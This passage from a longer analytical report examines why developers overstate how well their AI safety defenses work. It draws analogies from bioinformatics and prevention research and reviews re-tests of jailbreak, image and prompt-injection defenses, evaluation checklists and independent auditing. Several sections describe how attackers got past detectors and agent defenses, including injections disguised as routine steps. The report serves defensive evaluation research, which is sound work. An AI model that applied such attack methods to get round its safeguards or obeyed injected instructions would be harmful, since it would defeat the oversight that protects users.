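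Researchers who develop methods for analyzing biological data are in a similar position to those who develop AI defenses. Journals often require them to compare a new method with existing ones, which makes them "judge, jury and executioner", according to *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011). Norel and colleagues surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods. The researchers' own method was the best on every measure in 39 of the papers and on most measures in the other 18.

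Norel and colleagues attribute much of this to selective reporting, because authors' methods were more likely to win on every performance measure when fewer measures were used. This happened in 32 of the 40 papers that used one or two measures and 7 of the 17 that used three or more. We would expect some of that difference even without selective reporting, because a method is less likely to win on five measures than on one. The survey also found nine methods that someone else had assessed, four of which came out best. Nine is a small sample, but four out of nine is a more believable success rate than the 57 out of 57 in authors' own assessments.

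*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) found much the same in papers on teaching computers to sort cases into categories. Papers that introduced a new method very often ranked it best and were never negative about it, whereas studies that only compared existing methods didn't always find a winner. Neither survey can separate authors' bias from the effect of publication, because journals might have rejected papers whose new method lost.

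*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier et al., 2021) followed the same pairs of methods from one paper to the next. All the methods clean up data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. Suppose one paper introduces method B and reports that it beats an older method, A. Later, other researchers introduce method C and compare it with both. They want C to win but have no obvious reason to care whether A beats B, so their ranking of A and B is a fairly neutral check on the first paper's claim.

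The newer method ranked higher in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced it, but in only 64.3% of 77 comparisons in later neutral papers, with ties counted as half. Many papers contained several smaller comparisons, and when Buchka and colleagues counted those separately, the rates were 83.2% in the introducing papers and 61.2% in the neutral ones. The newer method usually did better even in neutral papers, so its authors were often right about which method was better.

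This design deals with one of the six explanations, that later tests are harder. A general improvement in testing would affect both A and B, so it shouldn't change which one wins. But the design doesn't remove the effect of publication. Authors whose new method lost to an old one may never have published it, and some of the published winners won by luck. Those lucky winners would tend to do worse in later tests even if every author was fair. The gap of 22 to 30 points therefore includes the effects of both authorship and publication.

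The measurement is also rough. The person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced the method and expected those papers' results to be optimistic. The study counted wins regardless of their size, and the comparisons overlapped so much that the researchers couldn't calculate a margin of error.

Buchka and colleagues describe one way the bias could arise without dishonesty. Authors look for a bug when their own method gets a bad result, but are more likely to accept a bad result for a competing method. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they lead authors to fix the mistakes that hurt their method and leave the ones that help it.

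Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a blog post on the same problem, suggests a way to use biased comparisons. Its author attended conference talks about programs that match short pieces of DNA to a genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The author concluded that Bowtie was the best, since it was the only program all the competitors rated highly.

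### Four methods tested on their rivals' terms

Surveys can't show what went wrong in a particular test, so Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022). They took two methods for grouping cancer patients by their molecular data, PINSPlus and NEMO, and two for finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than another, SFMEB and MBCdeg. They reproduced the tests in each original paper, then tested each method using the data sets, competing methods and scoring rules that its rival's authors had chosen.

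Three of the four methods did worse in the rival's test. SFMEB ranked first in 13 of 15 settings in its authors' own test. In the test designed for MBCdeg, it came last in 17 of 24 settings, although it clearly won in five of the others. MBCdeg came last in 10 of the 15 settings designed for SFMEB. Only NEMO did well in both tests.

Nießl and colleagues also changed one part of each test at a time, and found that the choice of data sets mattered most. This was surprising for the cancer methods because both teams had used the same kinds of data from the same public archive. The PINSPlus paper used 34 data sets and the NEMO paper used ten, all for cancer types also covered by the 34. The two teams had prepared the data differently, and probably used different versions of it.

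Nießl and colleagues don't assume that any of the authors picked data to make their method look good. All four tests seemed well thought out. An author may choose a kind of data they know well and then improve the method until it works on that data. The method ends up suited to that data and does worse when someone tests it on other data. Under this explanation, authorship does cause overstatement, but it does so through authors' familiarity with certain kinds of data, so paying them to be neutral wouldn't fix it.

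Two details of the experiment also count against explaining the overstatement by self-interest alone. The SFMEB paper miscalculated its scores, but the mistake helped the competing methods. When Nießl and colleagues corrected it, SFMEB won its own test more clearly than the paper had claimed. The paper on NEMO, the method that held up, reused the design of a comparison its authors had published earlier, so they couldn't easily have adjusted the test to suit NEMO. That is only one method, but it is what one would expect if flexibility in designing the test is part of the problem.

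The later test may also be wrong. Nießl and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise may contribute to the gap, since people who didn't develop a method may set it up badly. They list their own limited expertise with the four methods as a limitation of the experiment. They also chose only papers with working public code, which were hard to find. Four methods are too few to show how often any of this happens.

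### Programs that developers evaluate themselves

The same dispute about expertise exists in research on programs that aim to prevent crime or improve children's behavior. Trials of these programs have tended to report considerably larger effects when the program's developers were involved than when independent researchers ran the trial. This may be because developers' interest in the result biases the trial, or because developers deliver the program better by training the staff properly and making sure they follow the instructions. In the second case, the larger effect is real, but other people can't expect to get it without the developers' help.

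*Conflict of interest in prevention research* (2019) treats faithful program delivery and conflict of interest as separate questions, because a researcher can help deliver a program faithfully without a conflict of interest damaging the study. It also reports that two recent contributions to the debate opposed studying conflicts of interest at all, arguing that they don't lower the quality of research and are too difficult to measure.

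Some evidence suggests that delivery matters. *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion* (Valdebenito, Gaffney and colleagues, 2025) reviewed programs meant to reduce school suspensions and expulsions. It included nine British studies of how schools carried out these programs. Outdated materials, inconsistent school policies and resistance from experienced staff hindered delivery, while support from senior leaders helped. A developer who visits the school could fix some of these problems, and an independent evaluator might leave them alone.

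The effects of these programs are small, so even a slight bias could account for much of the apparent benefit. Researchers express the effects as a standardized mean difference, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. The original review, *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion* (Valdebenito, Eisner and colleagues, 2018), found a short-term effect of 0.30 across 37 studies. The 2025 update found 0.104 across 67 evaluations. If developers' involvement added 0.1 to the average, it would account for a third of the earlier figure and nearly all of the later one.

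The original review included only trials that randomly assigned pupils or schools to the program. The update added other kinds of study and used a different statistical model, so the fall from 0.30 to 0.104 isn't itself evidence of developers' bias. The update does call for more independent evaluations.

Programs against bullying have modest effects too. Gaffney, Ttofi and Farrington (2021), in *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, combined 100 evaluations and found that the programs reduced bullying by about 18–19% and being bullied by about 15–16%. The odds ratios were 1.309 and 1.244, where 1 means no effect. Many of the evaluations relied on children's own reports, so a program might have changed what children said about bullying more than how they behaved. An evaluator who hopes for a good result has more opportunity to influence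 measurements of this kind.

### How far the comparison carries

Gene-analysis methods and school programs don't face an adversary, but AI defenses do. A study of a bullying program estimates an average effect, and a neutral evaluator with a large enough sample should get close to it. Testing a defense means searching for its worst failure, and a neutral tester who doesn't find that failure will overrate the defense too. Some overstatement of AI defenses would therefore remain even if authorship had no effect.

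The size of the bias in other fields can't be applied to AI safety defenses. Buchka and colleagues measured how often a new method beat an old one, which is a different quantity from the attack success rate. Their figure of 22 to 30 points shows that authors' comparisons can strongly favor their own methods when no attacker is involved. It can't be used to estimate whether a defense with a reported attack success rate of 2% has a true rate of 25% or 90%.

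A successful attack is also easier to check than the effect of a school program. If a critic publishes a jailbreak, anyone with access to the same model can try it rather than rely on the critic's account, though people may still disagree about whether the model's reply is harmful.

The argument about delivery does apply to defenses, because outsiders can set up a defense badly. Kuo and colleagues took this risk when they trained their own copies of the defenses they attacked. Qi and colleagues avoided it by attacking the models the original teams had released.

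### Authors as attackers of their own work

Some people would argue that authors are the best people to test their own defense. They know which parts were hard to get working and which cases they never solved. They also have the code, the training data and the exact version that produced the published results. An outsider may need weeks to catch up, and can waste effort attacking a flaw that exists only in their own copy.

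The evidence partly supports this view. For example, the papers that introduced RMU and RepNoise reported that some kinds of fine-tuning could undo these defenses.

But people can know a design well without questioning the idea behind it. JBShield's own attack, for example, tried to change both of the signs the detector looks for, although suppressing either one would have been enough. Knowing the design may have made this harder for its designers to see than for an outsider who saw only the rule.

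If that is what happened, the cause is separate from self-interest and lack of skill. The authors could have been excellent attackers who really wanted to break JBShield and still have searched in the wrong place, because the same assumption shaped both the defense and the attack. A colleague who had never worked on JBShield might have done better, even if they had as much to gain from its success.

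### The critics' own incentives

Critics, by contrast, have a career interest in showing that defenses fail. A paper that breaks a well-known defense attracts attention, while a paper reporting that a defense survived may be hard to publish. If a critic attacks ten defenses, breaks three and writes about those three, readers will see only failures. So even if every published attack works, together they are a poor guide to what share of defenses are weak.

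An individual attack is harder to exaggerate. A bug that makes an attack fail leaves the critic with nothing to publish, and a critic who claims a false success can expect the defense's developers to check. Exaggeration is more likely to come from the test conditions. A critic may allow changes that the threat model forbids, count an attack as successful if it works once in a hundred attempts, or attack only part of the defense.

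The re-test of JBShield shows why the last of these matters. Derya and Sunar report attack success rates of up to 53.4% against JBShield's detector, in settings where the JBShield paper had reported 0%. The highest rate was 30.7% against the full system, which also tries to correct the model's response after detecting a jailbreak. Both figures contradict a claim of 0%, but the lower one is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use the whole system. All the results are for one small model, Llama-3-8B, so they don't show how well JBShield works on others.

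After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar proposed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures how closely the model's internal activity matches its usual pattern for refusals at several stages of processing, and flags prompts that resemble neither ordinary harmless prompts nor ordinary harmful ones. They got the idea by studying the prompts that had beaten JBShield. They then tested the new detector themselves on the same kind of prompt and reported an AUROC of 0.99, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt 99% of the time.

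That figure is weak evidence of how the replacement would handle a new attack, because Derya and Sunar designed it around the old attack. They knew this, so they also designed the attack mentioned earlier, which had a 7% success rate. But JBShield had also reported an attack on its own defense, so the 7% deserves the same caution as JBShield's 0% did, even though Derya and Sunar had just exposed someone else's mistake. They are cautious too, describing the reason for their defense's robustness, "if any", as a hypothesis.

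This combination of roles is common, so readers should separate the two claims in such papers. The critics' attack on the old defense is evidence that anyone can check, but their claim about the replacement is an author-reported result, as is the comparison in which the replacement wins. Their ranking of other people's defenses is more useful, because a team that tests five rival defenses wants all five to lose to its own but usually doesn't care which of them comes second. The conference speakers' opinion of Bowtie was more useful for the same reason.

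Even that ranking can mislead if the team happens to use attacks that exploit one rival defense's weaknesses. It is more convincing when several competing teams, using different attacks, rank the same defense near the top.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of the re-tests of AI defenses described so far can isolate the effect of authorship, because the outsiders also differed from the authors in skill, effort or the attacks available to them. An experiment could hold these constant by randomly assigning who becomes an author.

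The organizers would recruit pairs of teams with similar experience of building and attacking AI systems. In each pair, a coin toss would decide which team develops a defense while the other works on something unrelated for the same length of time. Nobody could change the defense once it was finished. Both teams would then receive the same code, weights and documentation, and attack the defense separately with equal time and computing power. Judges would score the attacks without knowing which team made them, and the organizers would publish every result, including those for defenses that failed immediately.

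Random assignment would make authors and outsiders equally skilled on average. Equal budgets would remove the difference in effort, and publishing every result would remove publication bias. Both teams would attack at the same time, so neither would benefit from later research, and no critic would choose which defense to test. If the outsiders still had a higher attack success rate across many pairs of teams, authorship would be the likely cause. If the authors did better, their knowledge of the design would have helped them more than any bias hurt them.

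The organizers could also vary the rewards to find out why authorship matters. Half the author teams, again chosen at random, would earn the same reward as the outsiders for each successful attack. The other half would earn a prize if their defense survived, which is closer to how publication rewards authors now. If the gap appeared only among teams rewarded for survival, self-interest would be the cause. If it appeared in both groups, the more likely cause would be that authors attack with the same assumptions they used to build the defense.

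Building dozens of new defenses would be expensive. A cheaper version would follow Nießl and colleagues and have teams swap defenses that already exist. Let y(i, j) be the attack success rate of team i against the defense built by team j. Assume that this rate depends on the team's skill, the weakness of the defense and a penalty β that applies only when a team attacks its own work. For two teams,

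β = [y(1, 2) + y(2, 1) − y(1, 1) − y(2, 2)] / 2

Each team's skill and each defense's weakness appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Suppose team 1 succeeds 10% of the time against its own defense and 50% against team 2's, while team 2 succeeds 20% of the time against its own and 30% against team 1's. Then β is (50 + 30 − 10 − 20) / 2, or 25 points. One pair would prove little, because a single lucky idea could produce a gap that large. The calculation also assumes that the effects add up, which fails when rates are close to 0% or 100%. Finally, the swap covers only defenses that survived long enough for someone to publish them.

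Either version would also show how much authors and outsiders each miss, even when their scores match. Suppose each team achieves 30 of 100 harmful goals, but only partly the same ones, so that together they achieve 50. Each team alone would then have understated the defense's weakness by at least 20 points, and replacing the author with an outsider would not have helped.

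## Evaluation rules and independent testing

Authors may overrate their defenses because they lack the skill or time to test them well, in which case better instructions and tools might fix much of the problem. But if their attacks rest on the same assumptions as the defense, other people have to do the testing.

### Checks that authors can run

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues gave researchers a checklist for testing image defenses. They included each item because it would have exposed flaws in several published tests.

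The list includes a precise threat model, which states what the attacker may know and change. Without one, a claim of robustness can be impossible to refute. The paper on Sabre, the image defense with the buggy test, claimed that the defense was about as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. When Nicholas Carlini re-tested it for *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Sabre's authors told him that they had meant it to resist only the specific attacks in their paper. They couldn't have made that reply if the paper had included a precise threat model.

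Adaptive attacks expose defenses that stop only attacks written for other systems. Carlini and colleagues advise authors to work out why existing attacks fail on their defense, then design a new attack that avoids the problem. They also warn that people easily believe in a defense they have worked hard on. Authors therefore need to change their mindset completely and try to show that it doesn't work.

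An attack can also stop too early. To check, the author doubles the number of steps and sees whether the success rate rises. On small photographs, attacks that use gradients generally finish within 100 or 1,000 steps, but attacks without gradients can need more than 100,000 queries. This check can miss a badly chosen step size, because the attack may then level off early no matter how many steps it takes.

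An attack with no limit on how much it may change the image should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack contains a mistake. For some limits, arithmetic shows what the result must be. Suppose each pixel's brightness x runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.5. Since |x − 0.5| is never more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into the same plain gray square, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The Sabre paper reported about 93% accuracy at this limit.

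Released code lets other people find mistakes that don't show in the paper and saves them a lot of work. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that studied nine image defenses in 2018 spent five times as long re-creating the defenses as attacking them. The checklist also asks for the exact trained model. Sabre's authors at first couldn't supply one for color photographs, so Carlini trained his own with their code. When he broke it, they replied that the defense needed different settings for those images.

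Several cheaper checks compare one attack with another or change one part of the test.

| What should happen | Likely problem if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| An attack of many steps does better than an attack of one step | The longer attack has a mistake in it |
| Allowing larger changes never lowers the success rate | The attack is flawed |
| An attack that uses gradients does better than one that doesn't | The defense masks its gradients |
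| An attack does better than random noise | The attack is missing adversarial examples that are easy to find |
| An attack succeeds when the tester fixes the defense's random choices | The attack itself is faulty, so randomness may not explain its failure |
| An attack succeeds on a similar model without the defense | Something other than the defense is stopping the attack |

Sabre failed some of these checks too. On recordings of spoken commands, its reported accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under a 20-step attack. Carlini gave GPT-4 the checklist and screenshots of the paper, told it where to look, and asked what seemed wrong. GPT-4 picked out both this result and the impossible accuracy on gray squares.

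Satisfying the checklist doesn't prove that a defense works. Carlini and colleagues think completely ineffective defenses could satisfy every item, and point out that some of the strongest defenses of the time didn't satisfy them all. The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly.

### Planting a weakness

Most of these checks look for signs that an attack has gone wrong. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test, in which the tester builds a weakness into the defended classifier and sees whether the attack finds it. The test works on one image at a time:

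1. The tester makes random altered versions of the image. Some are well within the allowed distance from the original, and others are exactly at the limit.
2. The tester keeps the whole defended classifier except its last layer, and trains a new last layer to tell the two groups apart.
3. If the new layer separates the groups perfectly, every version at the limit is an adversarial example, because the new classifier labels it differently from the original image. If not, the tester skips the image.
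4. The tester runs the authors' attack on the new classifier and records whether it finds an adversarial example.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The tester also tries about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random changes work nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, some of which Tramèr and colleagues had also studied. The original attacks on eleven failed the test. Critics had already broken nine of those eleven, so the test confirmed what people knew about them. No one had yet broken the other two.

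One of these two papers had reported 60.15% accuracy under attack. The attack it used found the planted weakness in only 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues read the code and found that part of the classifier kept adjusting itself during the attack. They fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the weakness every time, and the real defense's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

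The other defense used a detector to reject altered images, but its authors tested it with an attack that didn't account for the detector. An attack that accounted for it reduced the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the label the classifier had predicted rather than the correct one, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted test can't detect this because the modified classifier always starts out right. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

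All thirteen evaluations were flawed, so the result shows how often the test catches a bad evaluation, but not how often it would wrongly fail a good one. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses also failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks on those defenses exist. They also acknowledge that a good attack can fail the test if the tester makes the planted weakness too hard to find.

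This form of the test requires a classifier whose last layer the tester can replace, so testers of language models would have to plant weaknesses another way. For example, a company could secretly switch off its filter for one narrow subject and see whether its red-teamers notice. That would show whether they search widely, but not whether they can get past the filter when it is on.

### Whether the guidance worked

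Researchers followed some of the advice. By 2020 nearly all new image defenses had an adaptive test, and Tramèr and colleagues found that code was available, either publicly or on request, for all thirteen defenses they studied. But those defenses were still weaker than claimed, so researchers were running the recommended kind of test and getting wrong results.

Reviewers didn't always enforce the advice either. A leading security conference accepted Sabre in 2024, five years after the checklist appeared, although the paper included no adaptive attack, no attack without gradients and no test with random noise. The paper also compared Sabre with a badly implemented version of adversarial training. On images of handwritten digits, it reported that attacks on adversarial training succeeded more than 70% of the time, when the correct figure was about 11%. Carlini mentions that the same conference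 had accepted another defense with a flawed evaluation the year before. Two papers can't show how common such lapses are, but both got past reviewers who should have known how to spot them.

Zhang and colleagues also blamed poor methods after they broke Ensemble Everything Everywhere in 2024. Their own first report had contained a bug, and they added that researchers need to test their attacks as rigorously as their defenses.

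Testing of image defenses has improved since 2019, but it is hard to know how much the guidance contributed, because there is no comparable field that never received it. AutoAttack, a ready-made combination of four attacks, came out a year later and may have done more.

Language models provide a partial comparison, because many researchers began working on them without adopting the same testing habits. Nasr and colleagues judged in 2025 that adaptive testing of language-model defenses was "strictly *worse*" than testing of image defenses had been a decade earlier. They based this on papers that reused old lists of attacks or ran general algorithms without adapting them. They didn't count how many papers did this, so their judgment is an informed opinion about the field.

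Many of the 2019 checks also don't carry over to text. Testers can't check that an attack always succeeds once limits on changing the input are removed, because an attacker can usually type any prompt already. Gradient-based attacks work poorly on text, so another attack may do better even when the defense hasn't masked gradients. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update their models without announcing it. If an attack stops working, an outside researcher may not know whether the model has changed.

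Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper state whether it addresses a real security problem or tries to advance scientific understanding. A scientific paper could then study a narrow problem with exact rules, as image researchers did when they limited the size of changes to an image. They acknowledge that other researchers are less pessimistic. Some think the problems look harder because the field now studies real threats, and others think several imperfect protections together may be enough.

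The check on the number of steps does apply here, because testers can increase the number of attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, which it has since replaced. In a test of prompt injection against coding agents, the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so some goals must have been much harder than others, which a reader could not have worked out from the 4.7% alone.

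### When a standard attack becomes a target

A standard set of attacks leaves authors fewer decisions about how to test their defenses, because everyone runs the same attacks with the same settings. But it also gives them a score to improve. If a team revises a defense until it scores well, the defense may do better on the test than against real attackers, even if nobody tries to cheat.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports how easily a defense could exploit the traces AutoAttack leaves in images. A simple detector that looked for unusual patterns in an image's frequencies spotted nearly all the images that AutoAttack had altered under the usual limit. Other attacks got past it more often. The paper concludes that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong, since real attackers would want to avoid detection. But AutoAttack isn't designed to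 fool a detector, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would stop an attacker who knew about it.

Authors can also substitute a standard attack for an adaptive one. The Sabre paper based its claim about adaptive attacks on AutoAttack doing no better than an ordinary attack. But Croce and Hein had described AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, so a good AutoAttack score was not meant to replace testing with adaptive attacks.

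*RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public leaderboard for image defenses, reports that its standard attack, AutoAttack, showed one model to be weaker than its authors had claimed but still overestimated the model's accuracy. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any other test has found. The organizers also promised to adopt a new standard attack if one consistently did better with a similar amount of computation.

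That column helps only if someone runs the other tests. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that researchers published one paper re-testing old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. A leaderboard could encourage more re-testing by crediting researchers whose tests lower a defense's score.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust a fixed set of attacks. Talluri describes one attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defenses. He also describes a study of 16 models in which accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose among nine types of attack. Talluri was presenting his own testing tool, so he had a reason to stress these problems. The study of 16 models also tested most of the defenses beyond what their developers claimed, so its result isn't evidence of overstatement.

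### What is still missing for AI agents

Tests of agents, systems that use tools on a person's behalf, have mostly relied on fixed attacks. Several teams proposed changes in 2026. *PIArena*, which presents a platform for testing prompt injection, found that defenses that worked on one benchmark often failed on others. It recommends that authors test on several benchmarks and run adaptive attacks during development.

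*AutoDojo* replaces the fixed attacks with a search. A language model reviews the attempts so far, generates a possible explanation for why some did better, and writes a new injection. The program inserts it into text that an agent will read during several tasks and counts how often the agent follows it. Five of the ten defenses in the study had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini, but the search got past four of them noticeably more often. Against PIGuard, for example, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0%. The exception was Progent, which checks each action against a policy.

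The attacker in *AutoDojo* sees only which attacks succeed and doesn't know which defense the agent uses. This matches many real situations, but Kerckhoffs' principle requires a defense to hold even when the attacker knows its design, and a defense that passes *AutoDojo* may not. A team could also tune a defense to the search, as it could to AutoAttack, although this is harder when the search writes new attacks than when the attacks come from a fixed list.

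Agents were also much more likely to obey an injection when the user let the content the agent read determine what it should do, for example by asking it to deal with an email. Users often make such requests, so a benchmark with only precise requests could make every defense look stronger than it would be in use.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* calls for better testing, but it measured fixed attacks on 420 cases and adaptive attacks on only 40, which it describes as a "vulnerable subset". Some of the reported rise in attack success may come from using cases that are easier to attack. Both kinds of attack should be tested on the same cases.

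*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, from the security company LaunchSafe, argues that the field still lacks a standard protocol that independent testers could apply to every defense that uses ordinary program code to control an agent's actions. In the protocol it proposes, an attacker who knows the defense's policy would try to disguise where a text came from and persuade the user to approve a harmful action. Testers would also report how often the defense asks for approval, because users who get too many requests may stop reading them.

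The researchers then tried part of this protocol on Progent, using a small model. Averaged over three kinds of task, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. With their adaptive attack, the rate was only 2.6%, but the 2019 checklist warns authors to be suspicious when an adaptive attack does worse than an ordinary one. The researchers suspected that their attack was weak. They had disguised the harmful action as a routine step to fool the part of Progent that updates its policy, and this probably made the agent less likely to carry it out.

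One of the three kinds of task also provided no evidence, because the attacks failed there even without a defense. The researchers didn't count this as a success. They read the agent's records and found that the planted instruction had reached the model, but the model hadn't followed it.

Progent has held up in two tests by outsiders, which is better evidence than most agent defenses have. But one attacker didn't know the design, and the other used a single handwritten template. A well-funded attacker with full knowledge of the design could still do better. In the LaunchSafe test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

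### Tests by other people

An outside tester's independence depends on the terms of the test as well as on who employs them. If the developer chooses the attacks, limits access or can block publication, the tester may find or publish only what the developer allows. The table lists the usual terms, though a contract or a law can change them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the attacks | Who pays | Access | Who may publish |
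|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Participants, within the organizers' rules | Sponsors, who may include developers | Usually the same as a user's | Mainly the organizers |
| Government institute | The institute's staff | Taxpayers | What the developer offers or the law requires | The institute, subject to any agreement with the developer |
| Paid auditor | The auditor, within the contract | Usually the developer | What the contract allows | Often the developer |
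| Evaluator embedded in the company | The evaluator, if the agreement allows it | The developer or an outside funder | Potentially close to an employee's | Depends on the agreement |
| Outside researcher with legal protection | The researcher | The researcher's employer or a grant | Whatever is public | The researcher |

Competitions bring in the widest range of attackers. But the organizers' definition of success can determine the result, as Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks showed. Developers that sponsor a competition may also influence which models it includes and how much the organizers disclose about each one.

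Government institutes may depend on developers for access to their systems, though not for money. If a company can withdraw its cooperation, an institute has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. A legal right to test would remove that pressure and let the institute choose which systems to test, including those whose developers would rather not take part.

Embedded evaluators can see what outsiders can't, such as failed experiments, early versions of a defense and records of real attacks. They can also check which version of the system they are testing, which would solve the problem of unannounced updates. But people who work beside a team may come to share its assumptions. If those assumptions are why authors miss attacks on their own defenses, an evaluator who stays too long could start missing the same attacks. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk.

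Legal protection for testers costs the least, because it only removes an obstacle. A developer's terms of use may forbid attacks on its system, and a researcher who breaks them could lose an account or face a lawsuit. Developers can promise not to penalize or sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting a weakness privately before publishing it. Legislators could also make this protection law. Without it, testers may need the developer's permission, as the Scale AI team did before its red-teamers attacked Cygnet, and a developer who expects a bad result can refuse.

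Many of the most informative re-tests of AI defenses, such as those of RepNoise and TAR, required no permission because the authors had published their code or weights. Researchers can rarely test commercial defenses this way, so they depend more on one of the other arrangements.

Promises and laws about audits can also differ in what they require the auditor to check. Suppose a company's policy is to test its filter on 1,000 known jailbreaks before every release. An auditor who checks procedures would confirm that the company ran the test, kept the records and told its board. The company could pass this audit with a filter that blocks all 1,000 jailbreaks but fails against the first new attack. An auditor who checks effectiveness would design attacks on the filter and report how often they worked.

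Checking whether a company followed its procedures is still useful, and could have revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors' chats. But it gives little evidence about whether the company overstates how well its defenses work. Readers of an audit requirement can check whether it includes an adaptive attack, a minimum attack budget and a duty to report the success rate. If it has none of these, a company can meet it without finding out whether its defenses work.

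### Cost, secrecy and captured auditors

Serious testing is expensive, and requiring it for every paper would shut out many university teams. The requirements could depend on what a paper claims. A team that makes claims only about how its defense did against a fixed list of attacks doesn't need to hire red-teamers. A company that relies on a defense to keep people from getting help with weapons should pay for a much harder test. Anthropic paid participants $150,000 in total in its first two rounds of public red-teaming, not counting staff time. Released code and automated attacks reduce the cost of testing for everyone.

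Companies also worry that testers will leak their models or that published attacks will help criminals. Testers can work on the company's own computers, and their reports can give the threat model, budget and success rate without the text of the attacks. They can also delay publication until the company has had time to fix the weakness. Developers shouldn't be able to use these measures to hide a bad result, so the two sides need to agree before testing starts on what the tester will publish and when.

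An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. A regulator or industry body could instead assign auditors, pay them from a shared fund and publish every result. It could also pay a bonus for successful attacks, but auditors might then interpret the threat model too broadly to earn it. Someone else should therefore judge disputed cases.

Regulators could also test the auditors by giving several of them the same system, with a few faults planted in it, and counting how many each one finds. A clean report from an auditor who finds none of the faults would mean little, though an auditor who finds them all could still miss a kind of weakness that nobody thought to plant.

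## How far to discount an author's claim

When a defense is new, often only its authors have tested it. Readers can still make a reasonable estimate of how well it works from what happened to similar defenses and from how the authors ran their test.

### Starting from earlier re-tests

Forecasters usually start with a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the new one. If outsiders had broken 15 of the last 20 filters of some kind, a sensible first guess would be a 75% chance that the next one will be broken too. The forecaster then adjusts that guess for how the new case differs.

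The table lists six re-tests that each covered more than one defense.

| Re-test | Defenses | How chosen | Substantially weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | From one conference, claiming to withstand attackers with full access | 7 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | From leading conferences, most already tested with adaptive attacks | 13 |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | 58 tests | Broad survey of models from 35 papers | 20, by more than ten points |
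| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 4 | Jailbreak defenses on one small model | 4 |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | 2 | Meant to survive changes to published weights | 2 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | Four common types, leaving out systems such as CaMeL | Most, to an attack success rate above 90% |

The four smaller studies with exact counts weakened 26 of 28 defenses (93%), but the broad survey found a gap of more than ten points in only 34% of its tests. People tend to remember the larger figure. Talluri, for example, says the survey found gaps of more than ten points "in most cases".

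The 93% is too high as an estimate for all defenses, because critics choose their targets and rarely publish attacks that failed. Suppose that 40 of 100 published defenses are weak. Critics attack the 30 that look easiest to break. Of these, 24 are weak, and the critics break 20. They publish all 20 successes but only two of the ten failures. A reader who finds 20 successes in 22 published re-tests concludes that 91% of defenses are weak, when the true figure is 40%.

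A forecaster can set a better discount by comparing a defense with others of its type. Both defenses that held up in the 2018 study used adversarial training, as do many of the models on the RobustBench leaderboard. For 98 defended models, the leaderboard gives both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy found in any test. In April 2026 the two figures differed for 16 models, and by more than one point for only four. The model with the highest AutoAttack score fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under an attack fitted to its defense. A forecaster can therefore take an AutoAttack score for an ordinary adversarially trained model almost at face value, though the leaderboard doesn't show how many of the 82 models with matching figures have been tested with other attacks.

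The claim for one model on the list needs almost no discount. A proof shows that the model classifies at least 32.24% of the test images correctly under any permitted attack, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true accuracy under attack is between those two figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

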